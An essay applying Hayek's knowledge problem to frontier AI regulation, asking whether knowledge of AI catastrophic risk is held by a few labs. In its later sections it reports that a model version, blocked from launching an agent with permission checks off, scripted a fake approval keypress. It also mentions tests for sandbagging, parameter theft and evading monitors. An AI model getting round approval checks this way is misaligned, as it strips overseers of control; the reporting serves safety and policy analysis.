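# Is knowledge about frontier AI risk dispersed or concentrated in a few labs?

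## Hayek's argument and the knowledge it is about

Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) was an Austrian-born economist and social philosopher who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 1974. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that a central authority cannot run an economy well because the knowledge it needs is scattered among millions of people and much of it never reaches the centre. This argument is known as the knowledge problem. Hayek aimed it at socialist planning, but later writers have used it against many other kinds of government action. Recently, they have used it against steering artificial intelligence, meaning deliberate action by a public authority to change the speed or direction of AI development.

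Much of the case for steering concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, and the fear that it could cause an AI catastrophe, meaning harm on a very large scale. This could happen because people misuse the models, or because AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can reliably stop them. A few companies, the frontier labs, train these models; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Hayek was writing in 1945 about an economy in which nearly everybody knows something useful that nobody else knows, so his argument may not carry over to the dangers of frontier AI. That depends on what sort of knowledge those dangers involve and who has it.

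### The dispute over central planning

The debate that Hayek joined was 25 years old by 1945. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, trace it to the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, who argued in 1920 that a socialist state could not use its resources efficiently even if it wanted to. If the state owns all the factories, land and machines, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Without those prices, a planner cannot tell whether a tonne of steel is more useful in a bridge or in a tractor.

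Two socialist economists, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, answered that a planning board could set prices. Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem* recounts that the board would play the role of the imaginary auctioneer in Léon Walras's model of the market, who calls out prices and adjusts them until supply equals demand for every good. According to an account published by the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), the board would rely on regular reports of which resources had run short and which had piled up in the preceding production period. Socialist managers would then base their decisions on the official prices, much as private managers use market prices.

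Hayek began his reply by conceding a good deal. If a single mind had all the relevant information, knew everybody's preferences and knew all the available means, he wrote, the rest would be pure logic. The known mathematical solution requires the marginal rate of substitution between any two goods to be the same in all their uses. Suppose a builder would be no worse off giving up two tonnes of timber for one more tonne of steel, and a wagon-maker would be no worse off giving up one tonne of steel for one of timber. If the wagon-maker gives the builder a tonne of steel and the builder gives up two tonnes of timber, only one of those tonnes has to go to the wagon-maker. Both are then as well off as before, and a tonne of timber is left over. A planner who knew every such fact would keep making swaps until no swap produced a gain.

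Hayek denied that anyone is ever in that position. The relevant knowledge, he wrote, "never exists in concentrated or integrated form", but only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces held by separate people. An economist who writes down the equations and assumes the data therefore leaves out the hard part of the problem.

Hayek pointed out that everyone who decides how to use resources is planning, the shopkeeper as much as the minister, so the dispute over planning is about who should do it. It could be one authority for the whole system, or many separate people planning in competition with each other. He also mentioned a middle option, delegating planning to organised industries, which he called monopoly. His test was which arrangement makes fuller use of existing knowledge. He thought the answer depends on whether it takes less communication to bring the dispersed knowledge to the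 central authority, or to give the people who hold it the extra information they need to fit their plans with everyone else's. His case for markets is that the second takes far less.

### Local knowledge and scientific knowledge

Hayek said the answer depends on the kind of knowledge. Scientific knowledge, as he used the term, is knowledge of general rules, such as how strong a given alloy is or how a disease spreads. It holds everywhere, and people can write it down and teach it. He contrasted it with "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", or local knowledge for short. For example, a shipper earns a living by finding cargo for tramp steamers (freighters with no fixed route) that would otherwise sail empty or half full. An estate agent knows little besides which opportunities are open this week. Someone in a workshop knows that a machine is idle or that a colleague's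 skill is going to waste. Hayek argued that such knowledge is just as useful to society as knowledge of a better technique, and he complained that educated people looked down on it.

He gave no formal definition. Four features of local knowledge recur through the paper, however, and the argument leans on all of them.

Hayek wrote that practically every individual has some advantage over all others in knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place, because no two people are in the same situation.

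This knowledge also changes fast. Knowing that a ship has an empty hold is useful only until it sails. Hayek claimed that economic problems arise only because of change, and that central planning would be much less formidable if a plan could be drawn up once and then followed for years. He thought planners underrated how much adjustment is needed to keep totals stable. Even a large mechanised plant needs roof tiles and office stationery, and the flow of goods holds steady because supplier B steps in as soon as supplier A fails to deliver.

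A central authority has to work from aggregate statistics, which people make by treating unlike things as alike. For example, a report that a district's 400 lathes are running at 85 per cent of capacity may be accurate, but it is useless to a manufacturer who needs one particular lathe, near the railway, this afternoon. The manufacturer's decision depends on the differences of place and quality that the statistician has to ignore. Hayek concluded that a planner would have to find some way of leaving such decisions to the "man on the spot".

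Finally, the knowledge can be used only if its holder cooperates. The estate agent must either make the decision or actively help whoever does. Someone giving orders from above cannot use a fact they don't suspect, and the person who knows it may have no reason to speak up.

*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) separates Hayek's diagnosis about knowledge (it is dispersed, tied to situations and quick to change) from his claim about institutions (decisions should therefore be decentralised). The distinction is worth keeping because the diagnosis could be right about the grain trade and wrong about reactor physics. It would then support decentralising decisions for the grain trade but not for reactor physics.

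### Tacit knowledge is something else

Writers who invoke Hayek often conflate local knowledge with tacit knowledge, a term from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Tacit knowledge is skill or judgement that its holder cannot fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines wrote that central planning failed because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately" (quoted on the blog Cafe Hayek by DBx, 2026). These are four different properties, and knowledge can have some of them without the others.

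Local knowledge and tacit knowledge are different, and they are hard to centralise for different reasons. The fact that a lathe is free until Thursday is local, but its owner can put it in a text message. A glassblower's sense of when the glass is ready is tacit but barely local, since it works as well in one town as in another. Some knowledge is both, such as a foreman's feel for a particular machine. Local facts are easy to state, but there are so many of them, they go stale, and their holders may keep quiet. Tacit skill may stay useful for decades, but it moves only when the person moves or trains somebody else. A government can therefore acquire a tacit skill by hiring someone who has it, but it cannot hire everyone who holds a useful local fact.

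Technology may also affect how easily local knowledge can be moved. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model this with a headquarters and two local managers, which a chain of cafés can illustrate. Each manager knows her neighbourhood's tastes, and the ovens are worth nothing without that knowledge. No contract can cover every contingency, so each party puts in effort according to the share of the proceeds it expects to bargain for. If a manager cannot pass her knowledge on, giving headquarters the ovens does not increase headquarters' own incentive to put in effort. But it takes away what she could earn by leaving with both the ovens and her knowledge, so she puts less effort into learning what her customers like. The total value is therefore larger when she owns the ovens, and the model thus derives Hayek's argument for the "man on the spot" as a theorem.

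Once AI can turn a manager's knowledge into data that headquarters can own, the advantage may shift to central ownership. In the model, central ownership is certain to do better if λ > 1 + 3α, where λ is the factor by which joint direction of the assets multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the fraction of that value she could realise alone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of Walmart, where they write that machine learning systems using detailed sales data can reverse the advantage a local shopkeeper once had in knowing what customers like.

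Not everyone accepts that this answers Hayek's point. Responding to a similar hope in a 2023 commentary, the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote that Hayek was concerned with adapting to change, which involves creating information as well as processing it, and that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with knowledge that cannot enter into statistics. *The Hayekian knowledge problem is epistemic, not computational*, a set of notes from 2026, argues more strongly that the knowledge comes into existence only when people trade with something at stake, so a planner has nothing to collect beforehand, however large the computer. That seems right about what people will pay for a new product, but it is much less plausible about the knowledge that a lathe is idle, since the lathe is idle whether or not anyone is trading.

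### Tin

Decentralising decisions solves only part of Hayek's problem. The "man on the spot" knows little beyond his own surroundings, but he still has to fit his decisions to what the rest of the world is doing. Hayek's answer was the price system, which he explained using the example of tin.

Suppose that someone finds a new use for tin, or that a source of supply fails. The few people who learn of it directly start to buy tin for the new use or look for replacement supplies, and the price rises. A manufacturer of cans on another continent knows only that tin costs more than it did last month, so she uses less of it or switches some products to another material. Her switch raises demand for the substitute, so its price rises too, and the people who use it begin to economise and look for substitutes of their own. The change reaches the makers of everything that contains any of these materials.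 Tens of thousands of people end up using tin more sparingly without an order from anybody, and hardly more than a handful of them know why.

Hayek thought it very significant that the cause of the tin shortage does not matter to the can-maker. She would act the same way whether a mine had flooded or a new industry had sprung up. She only needs to know how scarce tin is relative to the other things she might use, and the price condenses everything relevant about the mine and the new industry into that one number. Hayek compared her to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials. He claimed that people move in the right direction on remarkably little knowledge, not that they adjust perfectly, and he noted that prices work less well as they grow more rigid.

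The tin example works because people trade tin, which gives it a price; those who know about the shortage can act on that knowledge by buying or selling; and whoever uses up scarce tin pays for it. It is a separate question whether anything comparable could convey information about a catastrophic risk.

### What Hayek conceded about experts

Hayek conceded that "a body of suitably chosen experts" might have the best command of the available scientific knowledge. But he added that this only shifts the difficulty to selecting the experts, and that even if somebody solved that problem, scientific knowledge would be only a small part of what running an economy requires.

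Hayek's conclusion depends on the second qualification, which is a claim about economies. He said that who should plan depends largely on the relative importance of the different kinds of knowledge. Local knowledge matters a great deal in allocating steel, timber and labour, so the experts' advantage counts for little. Where most of the relevant knowledge is general and technical, the same reasoning favours the experts, and nothing in the paper rules out such problems. For example, his argument does not support letting each household work out the safe dose of a drug from its own circumstances, though the household may well be the best judge of whether the drug is worth its side effects.

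Hayek's remark about selecting experts deserves more attention than it usually gets, because whoever picks them may lack the knowledge to tell a good expert from a confident one. Hayek did not pursue this problem. He also assumed that scientific knowledge is "available", so that a well-chosen body of experts could obtain it, and did not discuss technical knowledge that a few firms produce and keep to themselves. Such knowledge is general in content, like the strength of an alloy, but it is concentrated, meaning that a few people or organisations hold it and others cannot get it. His two categories do not settle who should decide when knowledge is concentrated in this way.

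### From planning to regulation

A regulator does not need to know everything that a central planner would. A food inspector, for example, overrides a few decisions about food and leaves millions more to other people. A case against regulation therefore needs more than Hayek's paper, and Israel Kirzner, an economist at New York University, supplied the further argument in *The Perils of Regulation*, a 1979 essay that he reprinted in a book in 1985.

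Kirzner belonged to the Austrian school, the tradition of Mises and Hayek, and in *The Economic Calculation Debate* he credited the debate over socialism with helping that school to see the market as a process of discovery. His short restatement, *Competition, Regulation, and the Market Process* (1982), is the easiest version of the argument to follow. Kirzner argues there that a market is never free of error, but that errors create a reward for finding them. For example, a seller may accept a low price without realising that buyers elsewhere would pay more. Anyone who notices can profit by buying at the low price and selling at the higher one, which removes the gap between them. Losses similarly correct people who were too optimistic.

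An official may think that milk costs too much, or that too many unsafe toys are on sale (both examples are Kirzner's). Even if she is wholly selfless, she has no way of knowing the correct price or quantity, and no prospect of profit to help her discover her mistakes. Kirzner thought it more serious that her rule may block activities nobody has yet imagined. No shortage or queue will reveal this loss, because no one knows what would otherwise have turned up. In the 1979 essay he added that officials may step in where the market would have corrected the fault itself, and that their rules create new opportunities for profit, many of them in getting around the rules.

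The extension was influential. Acemoglu wrote that for decades Hayek's arguments provided the basis for rejecting all kinds of regulation, including rules on the release of new products. (Acemoglu himself thinks that AI, which large companies use to centralise information, may now require regulation for the sake of decentralisation.) But Kirzner's argument depends on more than Hayek's claim that knowledge is dispersed. It also requires that errors show up as profits and losses that somebody can act on, and that there is time to act. Kirzner explicitly judged the market by how well it serves the goals of its individual participants, a standard that does not obviously count harm to people outside a transaction.

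### The argument against steering AI

Put as an argument about AI, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The knowledge needed to steer AI development well is dispersed: many people each hold a different part of it, and nobody holds the whole.
2. No central authority can gather that knowledge in time and without losing what matters in it.
3. Leaving decisions to the people who hold the knowledge, with prices to link them, makes better use of it.

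So a central authority should not steer AI development.

The law professor Gregory Dickinson makes nearly this argument in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He writes that legislatures and agencies cannot gather the "vast, localized, dynamic information" that fine-grained decisions require, and he cites Hayek's passage on time and place in support. He thinks the problem is worse for AI, because regulators have to guess at the path of innovation and write down answers "before the questions have even stabilized". He would leave AI to general-purpose law, such as liability for harm and contract law, which courts develop case by case.

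The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind*, from December 2025, gives the fullest statement of the third premise. Its author calls Hayek's argument "decisive" for AI, arguing that companies learn more from users' billions of queries and millions of corrections than any oversight board could. When a product misleads or offends people, they complain or leave, and the company fixes it. This fairly describes how a chatbot's behavior toward users improves. The essay asserts that AI's errors become visible instantly, and its example is a teenager who becomes obsessed with an AI avatar, a grave harm but one that other people can see and react to. The description would not fit a danger that gives users no sign until very late.

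The policy analyst Adam Thierer applies Hayek's argument to the frontier labs in *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety*, published in City Journal in September 2026. He uses Hayek to argue against moratoria, licensing and the nationalisation of labs, and likens the debate over alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human goals and values, to the debate over socialist calculation. He asks, "Aligned with whose values?" Hayek's paper supports him on values, since Hayek held that only individuals know the relative importance of their own ends. But whether a particular model would deceive its testers, or help an amateur to make a pathogen, is a question of fact about that model, and knowing everyone's ends would not answer it.

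The phrase "the knowledge needed" in the first premise covers several different things. Rodrigo Marinho, in *A arrogância fatal da regulação da inteligência artificial* (2025; the title means "the fatal conceit of regulating artificial intelligence"), defends the premise by following the AI supply chain from lithium mines in Chile and Australia through chip factories to hospital software. He shows convincingly that nobody knows how to do all of it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* rests its case on the claim that no regulator knows what AI should become, which is hard to dispute. Neither point establishes that the knowledge needed to foresee an AI catastrophe is dispersed in the same way. A ministry that could not run a lithium mine or predict which AI products people will want in five years might still be able to learn whether a given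 model is dangerous, if somebody knows and can be made to disclose it.

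## What one must know to foresee or prevent an AI catastrophe

Whether knowledge is scientific or local is a separate question from whether it is concentrated in a few hands or dispersed among many. Hayek could treat these almost as one question because in his economy the answers mostly went together. Any expert could look up general rules in books and journals, while shippers, estate agents and foremen each had their own local facts. Dickinson does the same when he applies Hayek to self-driving cars. He writes that legislators would need scientific information about sensors and decision-making algorithms, as well as local knowledge of how each community treats its traffic rules, how good its roads are and how much risk each person will tolerate. He thinks lawmakers might in theory collect the scientific part, but could not collect the local part even in principle. But suppose a carmaker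 has discovered that its type of sensor fails in low winter sun, and has told nobody. This is a general fact about the sensor, yet a regulator will not find it in a textbook or learn it by asking motorists.

### Four kinds of knowledge

Crossing the two distinctions gives four cells, each with an example from AI:

| | Concentrated | Dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| **Scientific** | A training method that a lab has worked out and not published | What it takes to make a biological weapon, of which microbiologists, engineers and intelligence officers each know a part |
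| **Local** | What one version of a model did on a lab's computers last Tuesday | How thousands of hospitals, schools and firms use a released model |

A published paper on how language models work belongs in neither column, since anybody can read it.

Facts about a single training run belong in the bottom left cell. Anthropic described some in April 2026 in the system card (a lab's account of how it tested a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it shared with only a limited group of outside users. Anthropic's staff had been using earlier versions as agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and running code on their own. One version tried to start a second agent with the permission checks switched off, and the company's controls blocked the attempt. The model then started the second agent with the checks on and wrote a script that simulated the keypress a person would use to approve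 a request. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions, and adjusted the training several times with such behaviour in mind.

Knowledge of these incidents resembles Hayek's local knowledge in most respects. It goes out of date quickly, because retraining changes how the model behaves. Averages also hide it. On every assessment that isolated the model's own tendencies, all the versions seemed to pose less risk than an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the danger to the new model's greater capabilities and the new uses they made possible. Outsiders can learn of the incidents only if the company cooperates. The big difference is that practically nobody outside Anthropic could have known about the script, whereas practically everyone in Hayek's economy knows something useful about their own surroundings.

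Hayek's concession about experts was about general rules, so it does not automatically cover facts about particular models. A university researcher may understand better than anyone why models deceive people, but she would have to see the logs to learn that a particular version faked a keypress. Hayek's case for markets does not automatically cover these facts either, because a public authority could question a handful of labs, whereas a planner cannot question millions of shippers and foremen every morning.

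Even a single lab may have to piece this knowledge together from many people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how the independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks finding out whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. To assemble the evidence Anthropic held, METR reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

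### Seven things to know

The knowledge relevant to an AI catastrophe divides roughly into seven items. How fast each one goes out of date matters because a central authority has to react in time as well as collect the facts, as *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* points out in its account of Hayek. How well people can write each one down also matters, because they cannot pass on tacit knowledge in a report. The speeds below are rough judgements, not measurements.

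| Item | Who holds it | How fast it goes out of date | How well people can write it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the lab trained the model | The lab | Never for that model; within months as a guide to newer ones | Well, since data, code and settings are already in files; the researchers' knack less well |
| What an unreleased model can do | The lab and any testers it lets in | Weeks to months | Partly: test scores are easy to record, but nobody records an ability that no one tested |
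| How it misbehaved in training and testing | The lab, spread over its logs and teams | Weeks to months | The events well, their significance less well |
| The general science of alignment | Researchers in labs, universities and elsewhere | Years for basic results, months for results about current models | Well, apart from research judgement |
| Threat knowledge in biology and computer security | Government agencies, scientists, security firms and some attackers | Slowly in biology; sometimes within days in computer security | The facts well, practical skill poorly |
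| How and where people use the model | Users and their organisations; the lab sees part of it | Daily | Partly: logs contain the requests, but seldom what people did with the answers |
| What risks people are willing to accept | Each person | Whenever their circumstances change | Poorly |

The labs hold most of the knowledge in the first three items. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, write that developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, but keep much of this undisclosed. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article, Anthropic did not disclose the size, architecture, training data or training methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 when it released them. Training data matter for catastrophic risk because filtering them can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge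 about biological threats, as Bengio and colleagues report. Some knowledge of how a lab trained a model is scientific, such as a filtering technique that will also work in other labs, and some concerns only one training run, such as the fact that somebody forgot to apply the technique to one batch of data.

A later system card from Anthropic shows how little one can infer about a model from related models. On the company's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 misbehaved slightly more overall than Claude Opus 5 but less than Mythos 5. It cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 but was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints. A regulator who had studied those earlier models thoroughly could not have predicted this mixture without the new results.

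Insiders' judgement is harder to write down and share than test results. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model in a risk report, its own written assessment of the dangers of its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and concluded that the survey results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size and the wording and coarseness of the questions, and noted earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. A researcher may have a good sense of whether a model has changed her work but be unable to express it as a reliable number.

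The last two items on the list are the most like Hayek's own examples. A few models now underlie applications in health care, finance, education and other fields, and Bengio and colleagues write that both developers and regulators find it difficult to follow all the uses. Dickinson argues that people often do not know what risks they will accept until they must decide. He writes that before he chose fire insurance for a house he had recently bought, neither he nor anyone else could have known how much cover was best for him.

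Homeowners can each decide how much fire insurance to buy, but everyone has to live with the same risk that an AI system escapes human control. Even if we knew how people's attitudes to that risk differ, we would still have to combine them into one decision.

### Whether a new model may help to build the next one

A lab might use a newly trained model to write code and run experiments for developing the next one. This is internal deployment, meaning use within the company, whether or not the lab ever releases the model. The model might sabotage the research or hide a flaw in its successor. It might also speed up the work so much that people can no longer check it properly.

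METR's first *Frontier Risk Report* divides the danger that agents intentionally cause harm inside an AI company into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful things the agents could do. To judge them, one has to know what an unreleased model can do, such as whether it can carry out a hidden task without a monitoring system noticing. Anthropic found that an early version of Mythos Preview was meaningfully better at this than its predecessor.

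Motive is the reason an agent might try to do harm. Judging it requires the record of the model's misbehaviour and enough alignment science to interpret that record. The faked keypress, for instance, could be a clumsy attempt to finish the task or a sign of a hidden aim. After a substantial investigation, Anthropic was fairly confident that the worst incidents were attempts to finish a task by unwanted means. An outside expert could contribute to that judgement, but only after seeing the record.

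AI agents' opportunity to cause harm depends on facts about the lab, such as which computers the agents can reach this week and who is watching them. These facts are local in Hayek's sense, meaning specific to a time and place, and again the lab holds them.

Judging whether the model will make research dangerously fast also requires evidence from inside the lab. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's argument in its February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Access to such data allows METR to disagree with the lab on specific points. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible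 that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Knowledge of how outsiders use the model hardly matters here, because the model may have no outside users. What risks people are willing to accept matters a great deal, and the lab knows no more about this than anyone else. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating the decisions developers make about acceptable risk before they release a model. So the lab has most of the facts it needs to estimate the danger, but it can't infer from them how much danger the public would accept.

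Before Anthropic let staff use Mythos Preview freely as an agent, it restricted the model to a small testing group for 24 hours. A team ran about a dozen assessments in parallel, including checking whether the model deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities, trying to induce it to steal its own parameters, and replaying a week of real coding requests from inside the company. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended lifting the restriction. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation before the company did so. Anthropic later reported that the testing had missed the most concerning behaviours, which it discovered only while monitoring internal use.

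One reason was that many of the worst behaviours were rare. Suppose a model tries to get round a restriction once in every 10,000 responses. The chance that it does so at least once in a test of 1,000 responses is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent. In a million responses during ordinary work, it would do so about 100 times. Anthropic also mentions that keeping the testing group small limits the danger but makes it harder to try the model in the variety of situations that staff later put it in. Much of the relevant knowledge therefore did not exist anywhere when the company had to decide, and once it did exist, it was on the lab's own computers.

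### Whether a hospital should use a model for triage

Suppose a hospital is considering using a released model for triage, the sorting of arriving patients by how urgently they need care. It needs to know what kinds of patients come in, how its nurses write their notes, how long patients wait now and whether a doctor would catch the model's mistakes. No lab or ministry knows these things as well as the hospital's staff do. A hospital in a retirement town and another beside a ski resort could reach opposite decisions about the same model and both be right.

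General test results are a poor substitute for this knowledge. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models that did well on standardised tests, or benchmarks, still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. In another study they cite, models trained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that systems trained on past data handle common patterns well but can fail on unusual ones, such as rare conditions, where experienced clinicians still have an advantage.

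The hospital can fill many of the gaps itself. It could have the model rate every arrival for a month without showing nurses the ratings, then compare them with which patients turned out to be seriously ill. If it adopts the model and the results are bad, staff may notice within days or weeks and can switch it off. Any harm to patients in the meantime would be a real loss, but a limited one, and other hospitals could learn from it.

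The lab can still help, for example by telling the hospital if it knows that the model sometimes invents details missing from a patient's notes. But knowledge about threats and the model's ability to do AI research is irrelevant here. The decision depends on how the model performs in this emergency department and which errors staff and patients think are worth risking for a shorter wait. Dickinson's objection to detailed central rules applies well to this decision but poorly to the lab's, even though both could concern the same model.

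### How AI could move the knowledge

For Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the key principle of organisational design is that knowledge and decisions should be in the same place. An organisation can give the decision to whoever has the knowledge, or send the knowledge to whoever makes the decision. They argue that AI makes sending the knowledge much easier, which would change where several of the seven items belong.

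Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways this happens. AI makes existing records usable, for example by digitising archives. It extracts tacit skill from the traces experts leave, such as transcripts of their conversations and recordings of their eye movements. It also finds patterns that no person had noticed, for instance in fraudulent card payments.

Once headquarters can own the managers' knowledge, central ownership is certain to do better in their café model if λ > 1 + 3α. This condition follows from how the proceeds are shared. Headquarters and the two managers split them as if they arrived in random order and each received whatever it added to those already there. A manager arrives before headquarters in half of the orders, and then gets only what she could earn alone. She arrives after headquarters but before the other manager in one sixth of the orders, and last in the remaining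 third.

Let v be the value of a little extra effort by a manager when she works with headquarters and has only her own café. Alone with her café, she would realise a fraction α of v. If she owns the café, her expected gain from the effort is v/6 + αv/2, plus her gain from the orders in which she comes last. If headquarters owns both cafés and has her knowledge too, she can earn nothing alone, but joint direction of the two cafés multiplies v by λ, so she gets λv/6 plus the same gain from the orders in which she comes last. That gain doesn't change because all the people and cafés are then together, whoever owns them. She therefore has more reason to make the effort under central ownership if λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters' own incentives are never weaker under central ownership.

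AI also increases the amount of information that headquarters can process. For N similar managers, when headquarters can keep track of only K cafés, central ownership is certain to do better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose a chain has 100 cafés, α = 0.2, and joint direction raises the value of effort by half, so λ = 1.5. If headquarters can keep track of only 20 cafés, the condition fails because λ would have to exceed about 6. The condition holds once headquarters can keep track of 81. Central ownership might be better even below that number, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

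Recording and collecting knowledge in this way moves it from the grid's dispersed column to the concentrated one. It stays in the local row, because a fact about one emergency department is still about that department even when a company in California holds the record. The change would be greatest for knowledge of how people use a model. By using AI to read millions of conversations, a lab could learn much more about its users than it could from any survey.

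AI can also gather information that is scattered within a lab. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude had mistakenly been connected to the open internet during some cybersecurity tests, after being told it was in a simulation without internet access. To look for further cases, the company scanned its transcripts for signs such as public web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. At a minute per transcript, this review would have taken one person more than 75 working years. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

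In both examples the lab acts as headquarters. A government would benefit only if it too received the records or findings, although logs are certainly easier to share than intuitions.

The model also assumes that knowledge flows inwards. Goldfarb objects in a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, that tacit knowledge often sits at headquarters. A franchise chain's head office, for example, has the skill in marketing and supply, and the franchise manual already covers many local decisions. AI could give a café owner that skill and let her do without the chain. Goldfarb adds that the same spread of ability could make cyberattacks and attacks with advanced weapons easier to carry out. Threat knowledge now split among specialists could then reach anyone with access to a capable AI model.

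People also may not share what they know. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that many will. When an expert solves an unusual problem and a system records the solution, some of her private skill becomes capital that a company can own. Each expert does best by accepting high pay to check AI's work before her skill loses its value, even if experts as a group would be better off refusing. But *Hivemind* (2026), which is about knowledge-sharing in organisations, cites research showing that people are often too busy to explain what they know, and that some deliberately hide it from colleagues, for reasons including competition. Both seem likely in a frontier lab, where skills are valuable and everyone is in a hurry.

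Some knowledge may be hard to record even when the people who have it are willing to share it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports an argument by Collins and Thorne that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using tacit knowledge, which forms when small, closed groups of experts talk to one another. They argue that language models cannot currently access this knowledge. If they are right, AI could collect everything an alignment team has written and still miss part of how the team decides which warning signs to worry about.

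Speed is another limit. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that local decisions may have the advantage in periods of turbulence and innovation, when responding quickly to local information is especially valuable. Frontier AI development is in such a period, so a complete record of last month's model may not help much with this month's.

The model also includes only the value that headquarters and the managers share, and leaves out harm to anyone else. It can explain why a lab would gain from collecting knowledge about its AI models and their users, but a lab could become more efficient in this sense while the risk to everyone else increased.

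## What the labs know that others do not

Only a handful of companies can observe the training of frontier AI at first hand, because few organisations can pay for it. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. Anyone can question a released chatbot to see how it answers, but somebody has to train a model larger than any existing one to find out how it will behave. A university group can learn a lot from small models, but it has no sure way of telling which of its findings will hold at the largest scale.

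Labs use new models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them, which keeps outsiders ignorant for longer than cost alone would. In a risk report of August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2 that it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Someone who followed only Anthropic's product launches would not have known about the model.

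Labs also have commercial and security reasons to keep quiet about what they learn. A training method is worth most to a lab while its rivals lack it. Publishing can also be dangerous. A list of questions that get past a model's bioweapon filter, for instance, would be as useful to a terrorist as to a safety researcher. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons, explaining that the company cannot share everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about training or compute (computing power). Security is the more respectable reason to give, and outsiders usually can't tell which reason explains a particular omission.

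### Unobserved facts and undisclosed ones

Outsiders may not know a fact because they can't observe it, or because a lab has observed it and keeps it to itself. Both reasons applied in turn to a gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters, which are classifiers, programs that check conversations and block help with building biological weapons. The company first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but The Next Web reports that they did not run on its contractors' 133 million chats until April 2026. Nobody could have discovered this by testing the public product. Anthropic itself had not noticed the gap earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Once the company knew, it could have said nothing, but it published the lapse in August.

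A legal duty to publish known safety problems would have helped only after Anthropic discovered the gap. Discovering it required checking whether the filters were running, which only the company's staff, or people with similar access, could do. Outsiders can more easily assess what an unreleased model can do, since a competent tester could measure this about as well as the lab's own staff if the lab let the tester use the model.

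Labs know their own training data, development problems and test results, but Bengio and colleagues list all three as often undisclosed. This is an information asymmetry, in which one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not. Without the training data, a regulator can't check whether the lab removed texts about dangerous pathogens. If she doesn't know what went wrong during development, she may take a model's good behaviour for granted when the lab had to train a bad habit out of it three times. If she can't see the internal test results, she has to repeat the tests or rely on the lab's account of them.

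Their report also describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The usual explanation is that evidence about AI risks emerges slowly. Information asymmetry makes the dilemma worse, because a government may be waiting for evidence that a company already has. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, but as of February 2026 most such efforts were voluntary.

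Labs can still disclose a lot voluntarily. The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of these reports but came to think that the August one revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic had no obligation to publish. He found it moderately reassuring, provided that the company was not silently leaving out the worst, which readers of the public report cannot check.

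### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence of how much outsiders miss. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and it published the assessment on 5 November.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the project took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly to analyse data. It interviewed staff and saw figures on pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of text) and reinforcement learning (a later stage of learning by trial and error). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what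 it saw, which also includes analyses of how much AI speeds up the work and forecasts of how a future model would score.

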